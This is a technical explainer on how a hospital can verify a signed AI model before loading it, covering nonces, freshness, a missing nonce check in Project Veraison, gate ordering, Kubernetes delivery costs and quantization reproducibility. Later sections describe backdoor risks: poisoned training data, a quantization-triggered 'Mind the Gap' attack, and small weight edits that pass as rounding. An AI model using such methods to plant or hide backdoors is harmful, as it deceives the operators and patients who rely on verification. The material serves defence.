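An attacker can't reuse an answer recorded in April to pass a check in May, because the gate sends new random bytes (a nonce) with each request and the answer must contain them. The gate doesn't need an accurate clock or a memory of earlier versions. If it measures at most ten seconds between sending the nonce and receiving the answer, Northlake signed the answer at most ten seconds ago. A nonce gives the earliest possible date for a signature, while a trusted timestamp gives the latest.

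The release statement can't include the hospital's nonce, because Northlake signed the statement before the hospital chose the nonce. The hospital therefore needs a live answer about the release, so Northlake's server has to be available whenever any hospital loads the model. Northlake also learns when each hospital loads it. The nonce must be unpredictable, or an attacker could collect answers in advance.

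The third approach uses *epoch IDs*, values that a central distributor sends to everyone at regular intervals. Northlake includes the latest ID in its signed pointer, and the gate checks that it has received the same ID recently. Only the distributor needs a clock, and one pointer works for all 50 hospitals. Because messages can arrive late, the IETF recommends that verifiers accept several recent IDs. If the ID changes every hour and can arrive up to three hours late, the gate has to accept about three past IDs, so an attacker has about three hours to replay an outdated pointer.

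An attacker on the network can keep the gate in an old epoch by blocking new epoch IDs, or make old information look fresh by delaying them. In the same RFC, Birkholz and colleagues (2023) note that a transport that reveals missing or reordered messages mitigates blocking and reordering, but not delay.

Common formats for these values are still in development. *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2025) defines several types, including the RFC 3161 token. The IETF's *Epoch Markers* (2026) was still a draft in July 2026.

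### A missing nonce check in Project Veraison

A nonce protects the verifier only if some program checks it. *AEX* (Guan, 2026), a proposal for signing the answers of language-model services, lets the user send a nonce that the service returns. Guan notes that this can help detect replays when the verifier also has a freshness rule or remembers earlier answers.

Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, found a verifier without such a check. Project Veraison is open-source software for checking hardware attestations. The affected parts handle the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores digests of the software on a computer. The chip can sign a summary of these digests, called a *quote*, which has an ExtraData field for the verifier's nonce.

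Sokolov used a software imitation of a TPM on a single workstation. The test had four steps:

1. Store four digests in the TPM, including one of the recorded outcome of an AI agent's action.
2. Give Veraison the TPM's public key and the expected summary of the four digests.
3. Open a session with Veraison, which issues a 32-byte nonce.
4. Have the TPM sign a quote containing the nonce, and submit it.

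Veraison accepted the correct quote. It rejected a quote with a different outcome and a quote in which Sokolov had changed one byte after signing. But Sokolov found no code for rejecting a replayed quote. Veraison checked the signature and the summary, but never compared ExtraData with the nonce it had issued.

The omission was easy to miss because Veraison's signed result included a nonce. Veraison copied that nonce from its own session, so it would appear in the result even if the quote contained a different one. An attacker who had captured one good quote could tamper with the computer and keep submitting the old quote as proof that it had not been tampered with.

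The fix adds one line of code that makes ExtraData available to Veraison's policy engine, and a short policy that compares ExtraData with the session's nonce. The policy must also convert between two text encodings that differ in two of their 64 characters. Without the conversion, about three quarters of genuine 32-byte nonces would fail to match. With the fix, Veraison accepted a quote in its original session and rejected the same quote in a new one.

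Both published results for this comparison come from the repaired software. Sokolov's claim that the original software accepts replays rests mainly on its source code. This is strong evidence, because a program can't compare a value it never reads. The imitation TPM doesn't weaken the finding, because the fault is in the verifier.

Veraison leaves the nonce check to a separate module for each type of hardware. Sokolov read the code of five modules and found the check in three, but not in the two for TPMs. The test covered only one of the TPM modules, so the finding about the other is based only on reading the code.

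Sokolov reported the problem on 28 June 2026. On 10 July a contributor proposed a change, which a maintainer approved. The change makes the nonce available and adds replay tests, but it doesn't include the policy that compares the two values, so operators would still have to add that policy or make the comparison elsewhere. The IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026) describes a legitimate design in which the verifier passes on the nonce and the recipient of the result checks it. With this design, each side may assume the other has done the check. The hospital should test its own gate by replaying an old, valid answer, because tests with altered files won't reveal this fault.

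### The age of the evidence

A current statement can contain old evidence. Suppose Northlake leaves version 2.3 unchanged for a year and regularly renews its statement. On 10 May 2027, the hospital's gate might find the following:

| Item | Date | Age | Hospital's limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northlake's statement | 1 May 2027 | 9 days | 90 days | Pass |
| Evaluation report | 20 April 2026 | 385 days | 365 days | Fail |
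| Malware scan | 28 April 2027 | 12 days | 30 days | Pass |
| Rules used for the scan | 1 June 2026 | 343 days | 30 days | Fail |

A gate that looked only at the date of the statement would accept all of this. Birkholz and colleagues describe separate checks for the time when someone signed a claim and the time when its content originated:

```
now - time of signing    <  limit for the statement
now - time of the test   <  limit for the evidence
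```

Each limit has to allow for differences between the clocks, and the second check works only if the verifier trusts the stated time of the test.

The hospital should set the limits according to how each kind of evidence becomes outdated. The evaluation report still describes the same files, but the hospital's patients may have changed, or the test questions may have leaked into the training data of later versions. A malware scan becomes outdated faster, because new rules can detect harmful code that the old ones missed in the same files. Repeating the scan with the old rules would update the date without adding information, so the scan report should include the version of its rules, much as Brömme has each record include the version of the policy behind it.

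The IETF makes the signer responsible for checking that old values are still fresh when it signs them. Northlake has a reason to treat old values as fresh, since a new evaluation costs money and might give a worse result. It is safer for the evaluator and the scanning service to date and sign their own reports, and for the gate to apply the hospital's limits.

An evaluator could still run a test in 2025 and sign the report in 2026. A trusted timestamp wouldn't reveal this, because it shows only that the report existed by a certain date. A nonce in the report would show that the evaluator signed it recently, but not when the test took place. If the test date matters enough, the hospital can send the evaluator new test cases that nobody outside the hospital has seen. The model's answers can't be older than those cases.

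## In what order should the checks run, and where are they enforced?

The hospital's gate has to combine its rules on identity, freshness, files and evidence into one procedure. For a signed release of triage-7b, the gate could run these steps and stop at the first failure:

```
1. policy     = the hospital's own policy for triage-7b
   key, alg   = the policy's key and algorithm for releases
2. type, body = contents of the envelope, as raw bytes
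   require Verify(alg, key, PAE(type, body), signature)
3. require that the policy allows this type
   statement  = parse(body)
4. require that this signer may release triage-7b
   require that name and version match the request
5. require that the statement is current and not revoked
6. copy       = private copy of the model's files
   require RootDigest(copy) = statement.artifact
7. for each kind of evidence that the policy demands:
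       report = the file that the statement lists for it
       require SHA-256(report) = the listed digest
       require a valid signature by an allowed signer
       require that it is about R, recent and favourable
8. write the audit record
9. load the model from copy
```

In step 2, the gate recomputes an HMAC tag with a key from its registry. For a Sigstore signature, the key arrives in a certificate, so the gate checks the certificate and its account against the policy before it uses the key. CoSAI recommends the same order in general, checking the signer's identity before the model's integrity.

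### Why the order matters

If the gate loads a model only when every check passes, any order gives the same result, but the order determines how much of the hospital's software handles an attacker's data before the gate verifies who sent it.

The key and algorithm come from the policy because an attacker who could choose them would choose ones that make a forged statement pass the check. The gate authenticates the statement before parsing it because an attacker may have written anything in an unauthenticated statement. If the statement gave a web address for each report and the gate fetched the reports before checking the signature, anyone could make the hospital's server contact any address, including machines inside the hospital's network.

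The gate compares the digests before it *deserializes* the model (turns the stored bytes back into objects in memory), because loading a pickle file can run code, and a check that starts afterwards may already be under the attacker's control. The hospital must also supply the checking program. In the fake Privacy Filter, the function with "verify checksum" in its name started the attack.

This order also saves time. Checking a signature takes a fraction of a second, while hashing triage-7b takes about 40 seconds, so the gate should reject an expired statement before it reads the weights. It could also safely check the evidence before the weights, since the reports are small.

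SLSA's *Build*, a guide to verifying software builds, puts the signature check first, then the artifact's digest, then the type of the statement. This order is equally safe, but it wastes time computing the digest when a large model arrives with the wrong type of statement. In SLSA's sample configuration, one builder claims level 3 on the framework's security scale, but the verifier trusts it only up to level 2. The hospital's policy can limit each signer in the same way.

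The identity in step 4 has to come from the certificate. According to Arch Linux's manual page for GitHub's *gh attestation verify* command, the workflow that makes an attestation can manipulate every value in the command's output except the certificate and the verified timestamps.

### Three runs and their records

Suppose the hospital requests triage-7b 2.3 three times on 10 September 2026. At 9:00 everything is in order. By 11:00 an attacker has changed the tokenizer on the hub. By 14:00 the hub has restored the tokenizer but lost the malware-scan report.

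| Audit record | 9:00 | 11:00 | 14:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | `release@northlake.example`, through P1 | Same | Same |
| Freshness | Current | Current | Current |
| Root digest | R, as expected | R′ instead of R; the tokenizer has d2′ instead of d2 | R, as expected |
| Evaluation report | e1, favourable | Not checked | e1, favourable |
| Malware scan | e2, favourable | Not checked | Statement lists e2, but the file is missing |
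| Decision | Allow | Block | Quarantine |
| Next step | Load | Tell Northlake and the hub | Ask the scanning service for the report |

The 11:00 record needs the words "not checked", because someone could read a blank as a pass. Each record should also contain the time and the digests of the statement and the policy. If the hospital tightens its policy in October, an investigator can still find out which rules applied in September. Koch includes the policy digest in a similar record, the *gate receipt*, along with any rejected or outdated claims, exceptions and the reasons for the decision.

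Koch also distinguishes permission from execution. The 9:00 record shows that the gate allowed the model, but the server might have crashed before loading it. The server should therefore write its own entry, including R, once the model is running.

If the signature is invalid, the gate should record the envelope's digest and source, and the reason for the refusal. It should not record "northlake" as the signer, because an attacker could then fill the hospital's log with false entries under Northlake's name.

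### Files that change between check and use

Suppose the gate hashes the weights in a shared folder and the model server opens them a minute later. Any program that can write to the folder can replace the weights in that minute, after the gate has approved them. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* gap. The hospital can close it in several ways:

- *Copy, then hash.* The gate copies the files to storage that only it can write to, hashes the copy and lets the server load only that copy. If it hashed the originals and then copied them, the gap would remain.
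- *Hash the loaded bytes.* The server reads each file into memory once, hashes that memory and deserializes the same memory. It must not read the file again. Many loaders *map* a file instead, so the operating system fetches parts of it from disk later, when they may have changed.
- *Check every read.* Linux's fs-verity feature stores a Merkle tree for a file and checks each block as it comes from disk, which also protects mapped files. The gate still has to compare the tree's root with a value it trusts.

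NVIDIA's *artifact verification* describes a tool that copies software bundles rather than models. Before publishing a bundle, the tool rechecks a private snapshot and publishes only the files in it. It also rejects symbolic links and unlisted files, except files with three fixed names.

CoSAI advises checking a model right after download and ideally again just before loading it from disk. The second check shortens the gap between checking and loading, but closes it only if the server loads the same bytes it hashed.

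Read-only storage has to be read-only for every program that could reach it. Kubernetes runs containers in groups called *pods*, and containers in a pod can share storage. Georgii Kliukovkin's *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* proposes a check that runs once, before the model server starts. The server then gets read-only access, but another container in the pod might still be able to write to the storage, so the design relies on every container there being trustworthy. The server also reuses the files without a new check if only its container restarts.

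An approval can become outdated even if the files stay the same. If the gate approves version 2.3 on Monday and Northlake withdraws it on Wednesday, the digest will still match when a server starts on Friday. Koch therefore proposes rechecking the digest, the policy and any revocation immediately before the action.

### When evidence is missing or a service is down

A missing report may be an accident, but an attacker who controls the hub can also delete one. The hospital should decide in advance how the gate responds to each problem.

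| Problem | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid signature or wrong digest | Block | The release isn't what Northlake signed |
| Missing signature | Block | An attacker can delete it |
| Missing evaluation or scan report | Quarantine | Staff may be able to get the report elsewhere |
| Genuine report with a bad result | Block | Waiting won't improve the result |
| Gate crashes or can't read its policy | Block | No check has taken place |
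| Northlake's server for the daily pointer is down | Block new versions; allow the approved copy for a fixed period | An outage shouldn't stop a model in use |
| New rule on trial | Allow with a warning | The hospital wants to know how many models would fail |

*Quarantine* means that the files stay where no production server can load them until someone decides whether to release them. Releasing them automatically after a few days would bypass that decision.

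Kliukovkin's proposal for the model-serving platform KServe has two modes. In *enforce* mode, any error, including a missing signature or a crashed verifier, prevents the model from starting. In *warn* mode, the model starts anyway and the platform reports the problem. Kliukovkin treats warn mode as a temporary aid for existing systems, with no integrity guarantee. Only cluster administrators may change a team's mode, since a careless team could otherwise turn off its own protection.

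Enforce mode lets an attacker who controls the storage prevent models from starting. Kliukovkin accepts this, and so should the hospital for new versions. For a version already in use, the hospital can avoid most of the harm by keeping copies of the approved files and attestations in its own store, so that deleting the originals from the hub doesn't affect a restart.

Doctors may still need an override in an emergency. Koch would record such a case as "waived", never as a pass, and limit the exception to one purpose and a fixed time. For example, the hospital might use a model for 24 hours even though its evaluation report is a few days too old. Under Koch's rules, nobody could waive the check that the evidence belongs to these exact files.

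### Four places to run the checks

| Place | Advantage | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to the hub | One check protects all users | A compromised hub can change the files or skip the check |
| Promotion into the hospital's store | Slow checks and human review happen once per version | Files in the store can change, and approvals can become outdated |
| Deployment | The cluster can refuse a model before it starts | The files may not have arrived yet |
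| Load | The check can cover the bytes that the server uses | Hashing delays each start, and every server needs the check |

SLSA recommends checking at upload whenever possible because every user benefits, but notes that this doesn't protect against a compromised registry. In Sigstore's plans for model hubs, a hub can display the result of its own check, and users decide whether to rely on it. The hospital assumes an attacker may control the hub, so it can't rely on the hub's result.

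SLSA also describes monitors that keep checking published packages and report any that fail. A report helps only if someone acts on it, for instance by stopping the model.

For triage-7b, the hospital should run the full procedure at promotion and a shorter one at load. At promotion, human reviewers can examine a quarantined report without delaying a server. The load check then only has to confirm that the files are the approved ones and that the approval is still valid.

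### A promotion gate for language models

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a gate of this kind for training, fine-tuning and deployment. It examines two sets of claims:

- *Training claims* cover the data, code, software environment, training settings, hardware and logs of the run.
- *Release claims* cover the model's identity, file format, embedded code, scan results, evaluation summary and required permissions.

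The gate checks the format, refuses unsafe loading methods, verifies any signatures and provenance, and scans the files for malicious code. It can also use signals from existing security tools, such as an unexpected network connection during a trial run. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and writes a machine-readable record.

In their example, a team downloads a model that has no signing identity and is in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing and how to fix it, for instance by converting the model to a safe format. The organisation may also load the model in an isolated sandbox. If the model starts unexpected programs there, the gate blocks it.

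Tan and colleagues verify signatures only "when present", so the check is optional unless the policy treats a missing signature as insufficient evidence and quarantines the model. The hospital's policy should do this for every model from a producer that signs its models.

They would also limit the model's permissions, file access and network connections after admission. These limits would help against an attack like the fake Privacy Filter, which fetched its harmful command from an outside site.

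This is a position paper and has no measurements. Tan and colleagues plan to measure coverage as the share of attack steps at which at least one rule fires. They also plan to count false alarms on harmless models, which will matter just as much because a gate that flagged everything would score 100% on coverage.

### A signed summary of the result

After promotion, the hospital's servers shouldn't have to repeat every check on Northlake, the evaluator and the scanning service. SLSA's *verification summary* defines an in-toto statement in which a verifier reports its result to others. The promotion gate could sign one with these contents:

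```
subject:             R
verifier:            hospital promotion gate
timeVerified:        2026-09-10, 09:00
resourceUri:         triage-7b in the hospital's store
policy:              digest of the policy
inputAttestations:   digests of the three attestations
verificationResult:  PASSED
verifiedLevels:      CLINICAL_USE
```

SLSA's own levels describe how secure a software build is, so they can't indicate that a medical evaluation went well. The format allows custom values such as `CLINICAL_USE`, provided they don't begin with `SLSA_`.

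SLSA requires seven checks from anyone who relies on a summary:

1. The signature is valid under a key that the user already trusts.
2. The subject matches the digest of the files.
3. The statement has the type for verification summaries.
4. The named verifier belongs to the key that signed.
5. The resource is the expected one.
6. The result is `PASSED`.
7. The levels include the expected value.

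The field in the sixth check is named `slsaResult` in SLSA's instructions but `verificationResult` in the format. A program that looked for `slsaResult` and ignored its absence would accept models that failed verification.

None of the seven checks concerns the date, and the format has made `timeVerified` optional since version 1.1. A summary made before Northlake withdrew a version would therefore still pass. The hospital's servers should require the field, limit the summary's age and check for revocation.

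A summary can also keep details confidential. Northlake could show its training records to an auditor and publish only the auditor's summary. Users would then depend on the auditor, and SLSA warns that a summary offers no protection if the verifier is compromised. Some tools, including Macaron, already issue summaries in this format (Oracle, *Verification Summary Attestations*).

### What delivery and checking cost on Kubernetes

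Kliukovkin measured how long a model server takes to make its first prediction with different methods of delivering the model. He used one cloud machine with 32 GB of memory and a disk limited to 125 MiB per second, and kept the model storage on the same machine. The test models were 2, 14 and 140 GB, the sizes of models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters. Each was a tiny working model padded with random data, because delivery time depends on the number of bytes. The figures are medians of ten runs, or five for the 140 GB model.

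| Delivery method | 14 GB, first start | 14 GB, later start | 140 GB, first start | 140 GB, later start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download from object storage | 138 s | 128 s | 2,319 s | 2,442 s |
| Container image in a helper container | 363 s | 15 s | 4,603 s | 16 s |
| Container image mounted as a volume | 443 s | 11 s | 4,586 s | 12 s |

Images are slower at first because the software writes the packed image to disk and then unpacks it. The machine then keeps the image, so a later start of the 140 GB model is 208 times as fast with a mounted volume as with a new download.

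He then measured the cost of SHA-256 separately:

| Method | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hash during the download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hash after the download | 203.6 s (+7.0%) | 3,406.8 s (+53.4%) |

Hashing during the download takes almost no extra time because the processor would otherwise wait for data. Hashing the large model afterwards is slow because it doesn't fit in memory and the machine has to read all of it from disk again. The 14 GB model does fit, and hashing it afterwards took an extra 13.3 seconds, so the hashing speed is probably about 1 GB per second. If the connection and disk were both faster than that, hashing would slow the download.

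A hash computed during the download covers the bytes only as they arrive, so the files still need protection until the server loads them. The measurements don't include signature checks. Kliukovkin wrote the code for the mounted-volume method and the proposal for checks in KServe, so he has an interest in the results, but he has published his test software and data.

The study found that serving-side checks were still manual, and they are harder to automate for models than for container images. The cluster's *admission controller*, which approves each pod before it starts, can check an image's signature, but it receives only an address for a model in object storage or on a hub. The files at that address may change before the model is downloaded, so the check has to run in the component that downloads it. Kliukovkin's proposal, which KServe's community was still reviewing at the time of the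 study, puts the check there.

Sigstore's add-on for Kubernetes fills part of the gap by checking models already on a storage volume. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* lists shared volumes as suitable, but the hospital must make sure that no other program can change the files on them after the check. Red Hat's version of the add-on checks models only for pods that an operator has labelled, although Red Hat's catalogue claims that it lets only models "with proven authenticity and integrity" into the cluster. The DevConf.CZ talk *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* (2026) describes a pipeline that combines the add-on with rules in the policy tool Kyverno that block workloads referring to unsigned models. The hospital needs such a rule too, because a forgotten label would otherwise let a model start unchecked.

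## What can be false although every check passes?

Suppose the hospital's gate has found valid signatures from every party in its policy, all the digests match and every report is recent. The evaluator's report gives triage-7b 2.3 a sensitivity of 94% for heart attacks. The gate has then authenticated this:

```
The evaluator claims: "The model with root digest R
                       detects 94% of heart attacks."
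```

The doctors need the part in quotation marks to be true, but the signature only shows that the evaluator claimed it. Suppose the hospital thought beforehand that the report had a 10% chance of being forged, and that 2% of the evaluator's genuine reports contain a serious error. If every forged report is false, the chance of a false report is:

```
before checking the signature:  0.10 + 0.90 x 0.02 = 0.118
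after checking the signature:   0.02
```

The signature removes nearly all the risk of forgery, but neither it nor a longer key reduces the other 2%, which is the risk that a validly signed claim is false. The hospital has to check the claim in some other way.

### The signer is mistaken or lies

In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested 305 downloadable versions of models that can write code, all from the official library of Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. Seven of them each solved at most six of 164 programming tasks. All seven were heavily *quantized*, meaning their weights were stored with fewer bits to make the files smaller.

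Patodiya rebuilt five suspect files from the original weights, and all five matched the library's files exactly, so nobody had corrupted them. If Ollama had signed these files, the signatures would have been valid and the digests would have matched, but users would still have received models that could hardly write code.

The fault lay in how the publisher had made the files. For one model with three billion parameters, adding a calibration step raised the score from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks, depending on the level of quantization. A smaller model from the same family worked without calibration, so the recipe alone didn't predict the failure. A short test was a much better predictor. Patodiya first screened every file with 15 tasks, and none of the 66 sampled files that passed turned out to be broken. The hospital could run a similar short test before it promotes a model, regardless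 of the signed reports.

A lie passes the gate in the same way. If Northlake trained triage-7b on records it had no right to use and signs a statement that it didn't, the statement is authentic but false. If the hospital later discovers the lie, it can prove that Northlake made the statement.

### The model was harmful before anyone signed it

If an attacker slipped poisoned examples into the training data, Northlake may sign the resulting weights without knowing they are harmful. The signature then protects those weights from alteration as well as it would good ones. Signing early, as CoSAI recommends, helps only against changes made after signing.

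Liu and Tsai discuss a harder case, an attack called Mind the Gap. The attacker prepares full-precision weights that behave normally until someone quantizes them. An evaluator who tests the full-precision model finds nothing wrong, and whoever quantizes it does so honestly. Every statement about the files is true, but the copy that users run is malicious. However, Liu and Tsai didn't get a working attack when they ran its published code on a model with half a billion parameters, in what they describe as a preliminary run.

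### The model that runs is a copy

A hospital without a large GPU might prefer a quantized copy of triage-7b. At four bits per weight instead of 16, its 14 GB would shrink to 3.5 GB plus some overhead. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, uses a file format called GGUF for such copies. It groups the weights into blocks, and stores a scale for each block and a small whole number, the code, for each weight:

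```
weight ≈ scale x code        for example, 0.34 ≈ 0.1 x 3
```

The program chooses the scale that minimizes the total error in the block. It can also use an *importance matrix*, a calibration file that records which weights matter most when the model processes sample text.

Northlake signed the original, so the copy doesn't match R. The *quantizer*, the party who made the copy, is usually someone other than Northlake. Liu and Tsai explain that accepting the quantizer's signature instead isn't enough, because a quantizer who plants a backdoor can sign the altered copy just as validly as an honest quantizer could sign theirs. Neither signature shows that the copy was made faithfully from the original. The quantizer could sign a statement that it was, but the hospital would again have only a claim. To test it, someone has to quantize Northlake's signed weights again and compare the results.

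The evaluation report for triage-7b doesn't automatically apply to a four-bit copy. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of small quantized models, warns that models of up to about two billion parameters can lose the definitions of rare words below four bits, even when their output remains fluent. At one common four-bit setting, all but one of the tested files with at least a billion parameters were stable, and the exception lost 5%. The four-bit copy may therefore be fine, but the study recommends testing the actual file.

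### Can an outsider rebuild the copies that people use?

To find out, Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two had no GGUF weight file, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. For one file in each, they checked whether an outsider could obtain everything needed to make the same file bit for bit:

- the full-precision weights
- the version of the quantization program
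- the importance matrix, if the publisher used one
- the build environment, such as the compiler, its settings and the type of processor

They read the files' headers and searched all 198 model cards.

| What the publisher provides | Repositories, out of 198 |
|---|---|
| Everything on the list | 0 |
| Weights and any importance matrix, counting weights from the declared base model | 148 |
| The same, but with the full-precision weights in the repository itself | 111 |
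| The llama.cpp version, on the model card | 19 |

The zero is partly due to the GGUF format, which has no field for the build environment. No publisher had fully described the build environment on the model card either. The figure measures what publishers disclosed. It doesn't show that anyone tampered with a file or that the files can't be rebuilt.

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories, all belonging to one publisher who discloses more than most. Each repository had a four-bit and an eight-bit version of a Qwen model. Liu and Tsai compared only the arrays of weights, because llama.cpp writes the importance matrix's file path on the publisher's computer into the metadata.

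| Information used | Exact matches on x86 processors | Exact matches on arm64 processors |
|---|---|---|
| Model card and the files it names | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Also the recipe for each array | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Also the right compiler setting | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The *recipe* is the precision chosen for each array of weights. The cards named only a standard preset, but for some models the publisher had stored certain arrays more precisely than the preset does. A rebuilder can read these choices from the header of the published file. A match then shows that the file follows its own recipe, but that recipe could still be bad.

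The compiler setting controls how the processor rounds when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Take a computer that keeps three significant digits:

```
1.23 x 4.56 - 5.60

round after each step:    5.61 - 5.60   = 0.01
round only at the end:    5.6088 - 5.60 = 0.0088
```

Compilers for arm64 combine the two steps by default, while the x86 builds in this test didn't. The tiny difference can change the scale llama.cpp uses for a block, which changes the stored codes. In a separate test, turning off the combined step made the results from the two kinds of processor match in all four formats. It had no measurable effect on quality in the one model that Liu and Tsai checked. A proposal to turn it off by default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

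The file that never matched came from an older release, which adapts the quantization code to the processor of the computer that builds it. The best attempt reproduced 170 of the file's 339 arrays. On arm64, two more files differed in one array, where blocks of zeros had different codes for the same numbers.

All these rebuilds used the publisher's importance matrix. When Liu and Tsai recomputed the matrix from the same text, none of its 186 entries exactly matched the published version. The typical difference was only about 0.006%, but using the new matrix changed 141 of the 335 arrays in the quantized model. The publisher therefore has to supply the original matrix and include its digest in a signed record.

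The trial covered only Qwen models and one IBM Granite model, all from the same publisher. Both Granite files also matched on x86 once the recipe was known. The trial tested only quantization with llama.cpp on ordinary processors, while other popular methods run on GPUs and may be harder to repeat. The trial suggests that a patient outsider could rebuild at least three of the 198 files by guessing the environment, but the total is unknown.

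### Recomputing the claim

Liu and Tsai propose that the quantizer sign a list of everything that went into the copy: the digest of the original weights, the recipe, the importance matrix, the build environment and the other files. Independent rebuilders would then repeat the work and publish signed results in a transparency log. The hospital could rely on those results without rebuilding anything if at least one rebuilder is honest and the hospital sees that rebuilder's result.

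Rebuilding requires each person to download 14 GB and use computing time for quantization. Publishers must also release the full-precision weights, which a company selling a secret model won't do.

An easier but much weaker check is for the hospital to accept a copy that differs only slightly from its own rebuild, assuming that rounding explains the difference. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, up to about two million small, evenly scattered edits could pass as rounding if the verifier had to allow for all the environments that Liu and Tsai measured. Liu and Tsai also made a few targeted edits, each too small for their test to detect, after which the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

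The hospital could instead rebuild a random sample of blocks. A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks of 256. If an attacker changed m of N blocks and the hospital checks k of them, the chance of finding a change is

```
P  ≥  1 - e^(-km/N)
```

If 100 blocks are altered, the hospital needs to check about 810,000 blocks for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one block is altered, the same chance requires checking 95% of the model, and checking all of it takes little more work.

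Exact rebuilding detects any dishonest change between the original and the copy. It can't detect a harmful importance matrix or the attack described in Mind the Gap, because repeating an honest procedure on bad inputs gives the same bad output.

A verifier can also recompute measurements. Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, describes a tool that copies the blocks of a language model (its main layers) into a simpler program and issues a certificate for each block. The certificate contains the digests of the files, a description of the test prompts and several scores. One score is the share of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, for which the copied block gives nearly the same output as the original:

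```
coverage = tokens with an error of at most 0.01 / all tokens
```

A separate program checks a certificate by comparing the digests, recalculating the scores and confirming that they meet the stated thresholds. Recalculating the scores would expose an invented number, which a signature on the scores would not do.

It also takes little time at this scale. On a laptop-class computer, extracting five blocks of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, took about 30 seconds for ten prompts, and running the whole copied model on the same prompts took about 16 seconds. However, the ten prompts contained only 251 tokens, and Andric states that the certificates guarantee nothing about other inputs. The copied blocks also used the original weights unchanged, so high scores were expected.

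BlockCert comes with a formal proof that limits how far the errors of single blocks can grow in the whole model:

```
total error  ≤  sum over blocks i of
                e_i x (L_i+1 x L_i+2 x ... x L_last)
```

Here e_i is the error of block i, and each L is the most a later block can magnify an error. The proof assumes that e_i holds for every input, but the certificates measure it on only a few. The bound is also far too loose to be useful. The estimated L values for five TinyLlama blocks were between 160,000 and 600,000. If all 22 blocks had an L of only 100,000, the bound would multiply an error in the first block by 10^105, but the largest error in the tests was about 2.

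Andric also asked the original TinyLlama and its quantized copy a handful of simple questions. The copy gave the same next token as the original every time, and that token was sometimes wrong. The certificate records whether the copy matches the original separately from whether the answer is right, as any evaluation of a quantized copy should.

The hospital could rerun triage-7b's evaluation if the evaluator supplied the test cases and the scoring program. But the evaluator can't always share confidential patient records, and once test cases become public, later models may train on them.

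### Letting hardware sign what it ran

When the verifier can't repeat a step, a trusted execution environment can sign a record of it, using a key that traces back to the processor's manufacturer. Laminator does this for evaluations.

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, apply this to a model's whole history. Their system, Atlas, runs each step in an isolated virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX technology. For triage-7b, the records could form this chain:

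```
record 1   prepare data   in: raw records     out: dataset
record 2   train          in: dataset         out: weights
                          + hash of record 1
record 3   fine-tune      in: weights         out: final weights (d1)
                          + hash of record 2
```

Each record contains the digests of the inputs and outputs and information about the software and hardware. Software inside the isolated environment signs it with a key generated there, and stores it in a transparency log. A verifier starts with d1 and works backwards:

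1. It checks the signatures and compares the files with *golden values*, digests that someone has recorded as known to be good.
2. It checks the hardware reports to confirm that the expected software ran.
3. It follows the hashes back through the chain as far as its policy requires.

If a cloud provider swapped the dataset between preparation and training, the input in record 2 wouldn't match the output in record 1.

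Spoczynski and colleagues ran what they call preliminary tests of the system by fine-tuning two fairly small language models, BERT and a model that ranks search results. Training took less than 8% longer, mostly because of producing the records, and verification time grew in proportion to model size. The 8% figure may not apply to a large model, because training one takes many GPUs and the paper lists hardware attestation for GPUs as an open problem.

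The hospital no longer has to trust the cloud provider, but it has to trust several others:

| Whom or what the hospital trusts | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| The processor's manufacturer | With a stolen key or a flaw in the chip, an attacker could obtain a report for software that never ran |
| Whoever sets the golden values | They could approve a poisoned dataset, and the chain would then be complete and correct |
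| Whoever reviewed the software | The expected program could contain a mistake or a backdoor |
| Whoever has physical access to the machine | Atlas doesn't cover physical attacks, or attacks that infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use |

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on protecting the servers that relay requests to language models, explains the third row. A hardware report identifies the code but doesn't show that it is harmless. For that, somebody has to audit the source and show that it compiles to the program with the reported hash. So somebody still has to rebuild the program, though not the model.

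Atlas also covers only what enters its pipeline. If Northlake added doubtful entries to the raw data before the first step, record 1 would contain the digest of the mixture and nothing about its origin. For convenience, Spoczynski and colleagues' prototype runs its checks in the same component that produces the records, so the hospital should run its own checking software.

### When the model stays on someone else's server

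Suppose Northlake offers triage-7b only as an online service. The hospital sends a patient's symptoms and receives an answer, so its gate has no files to hash. Northlake could run a smaller model to save money, and the answers might look much the same.

There is some evidence of this problem in practice. Guan cites an audit of 17 unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models and appeared in 187 research papers. Of the endpoints the auditors evaluated, 45.83% failed a test meant to identify the model behind them.

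With AEX, Guan's proposal for signed answers, the service signs the digests of the request and the answer together. When an answer arrives in pieces, each new digest includes the previous one, so the hospital can detect a missing or reordered piece. A trusted intermediary that rewrites the request or the answer has to add a signed receipt. The hospital can also mark the signature as required, and a service that can't provide one should then return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

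None of this identifies the weights. The name "triage-7b 2.3" in a signed answer is only the service's claim. Guan also states that AEX can't rule out hidden instructions to the model or show that an answer is true.

A hardware report can go further. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, run the model in an isolated environment that covers both an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. The software hashes the weights once when it starts. For every answer it then produces a signature of this form:

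```
Sign( Hash(system prompt, input record, model record, answer), nonce )
```

The model record contains the digest of the weights, so the signature ties the answer to the exact bytes of those weights. The hospital checks the signature against certificates from Intel and NVIDIA, and has to trust both companies.

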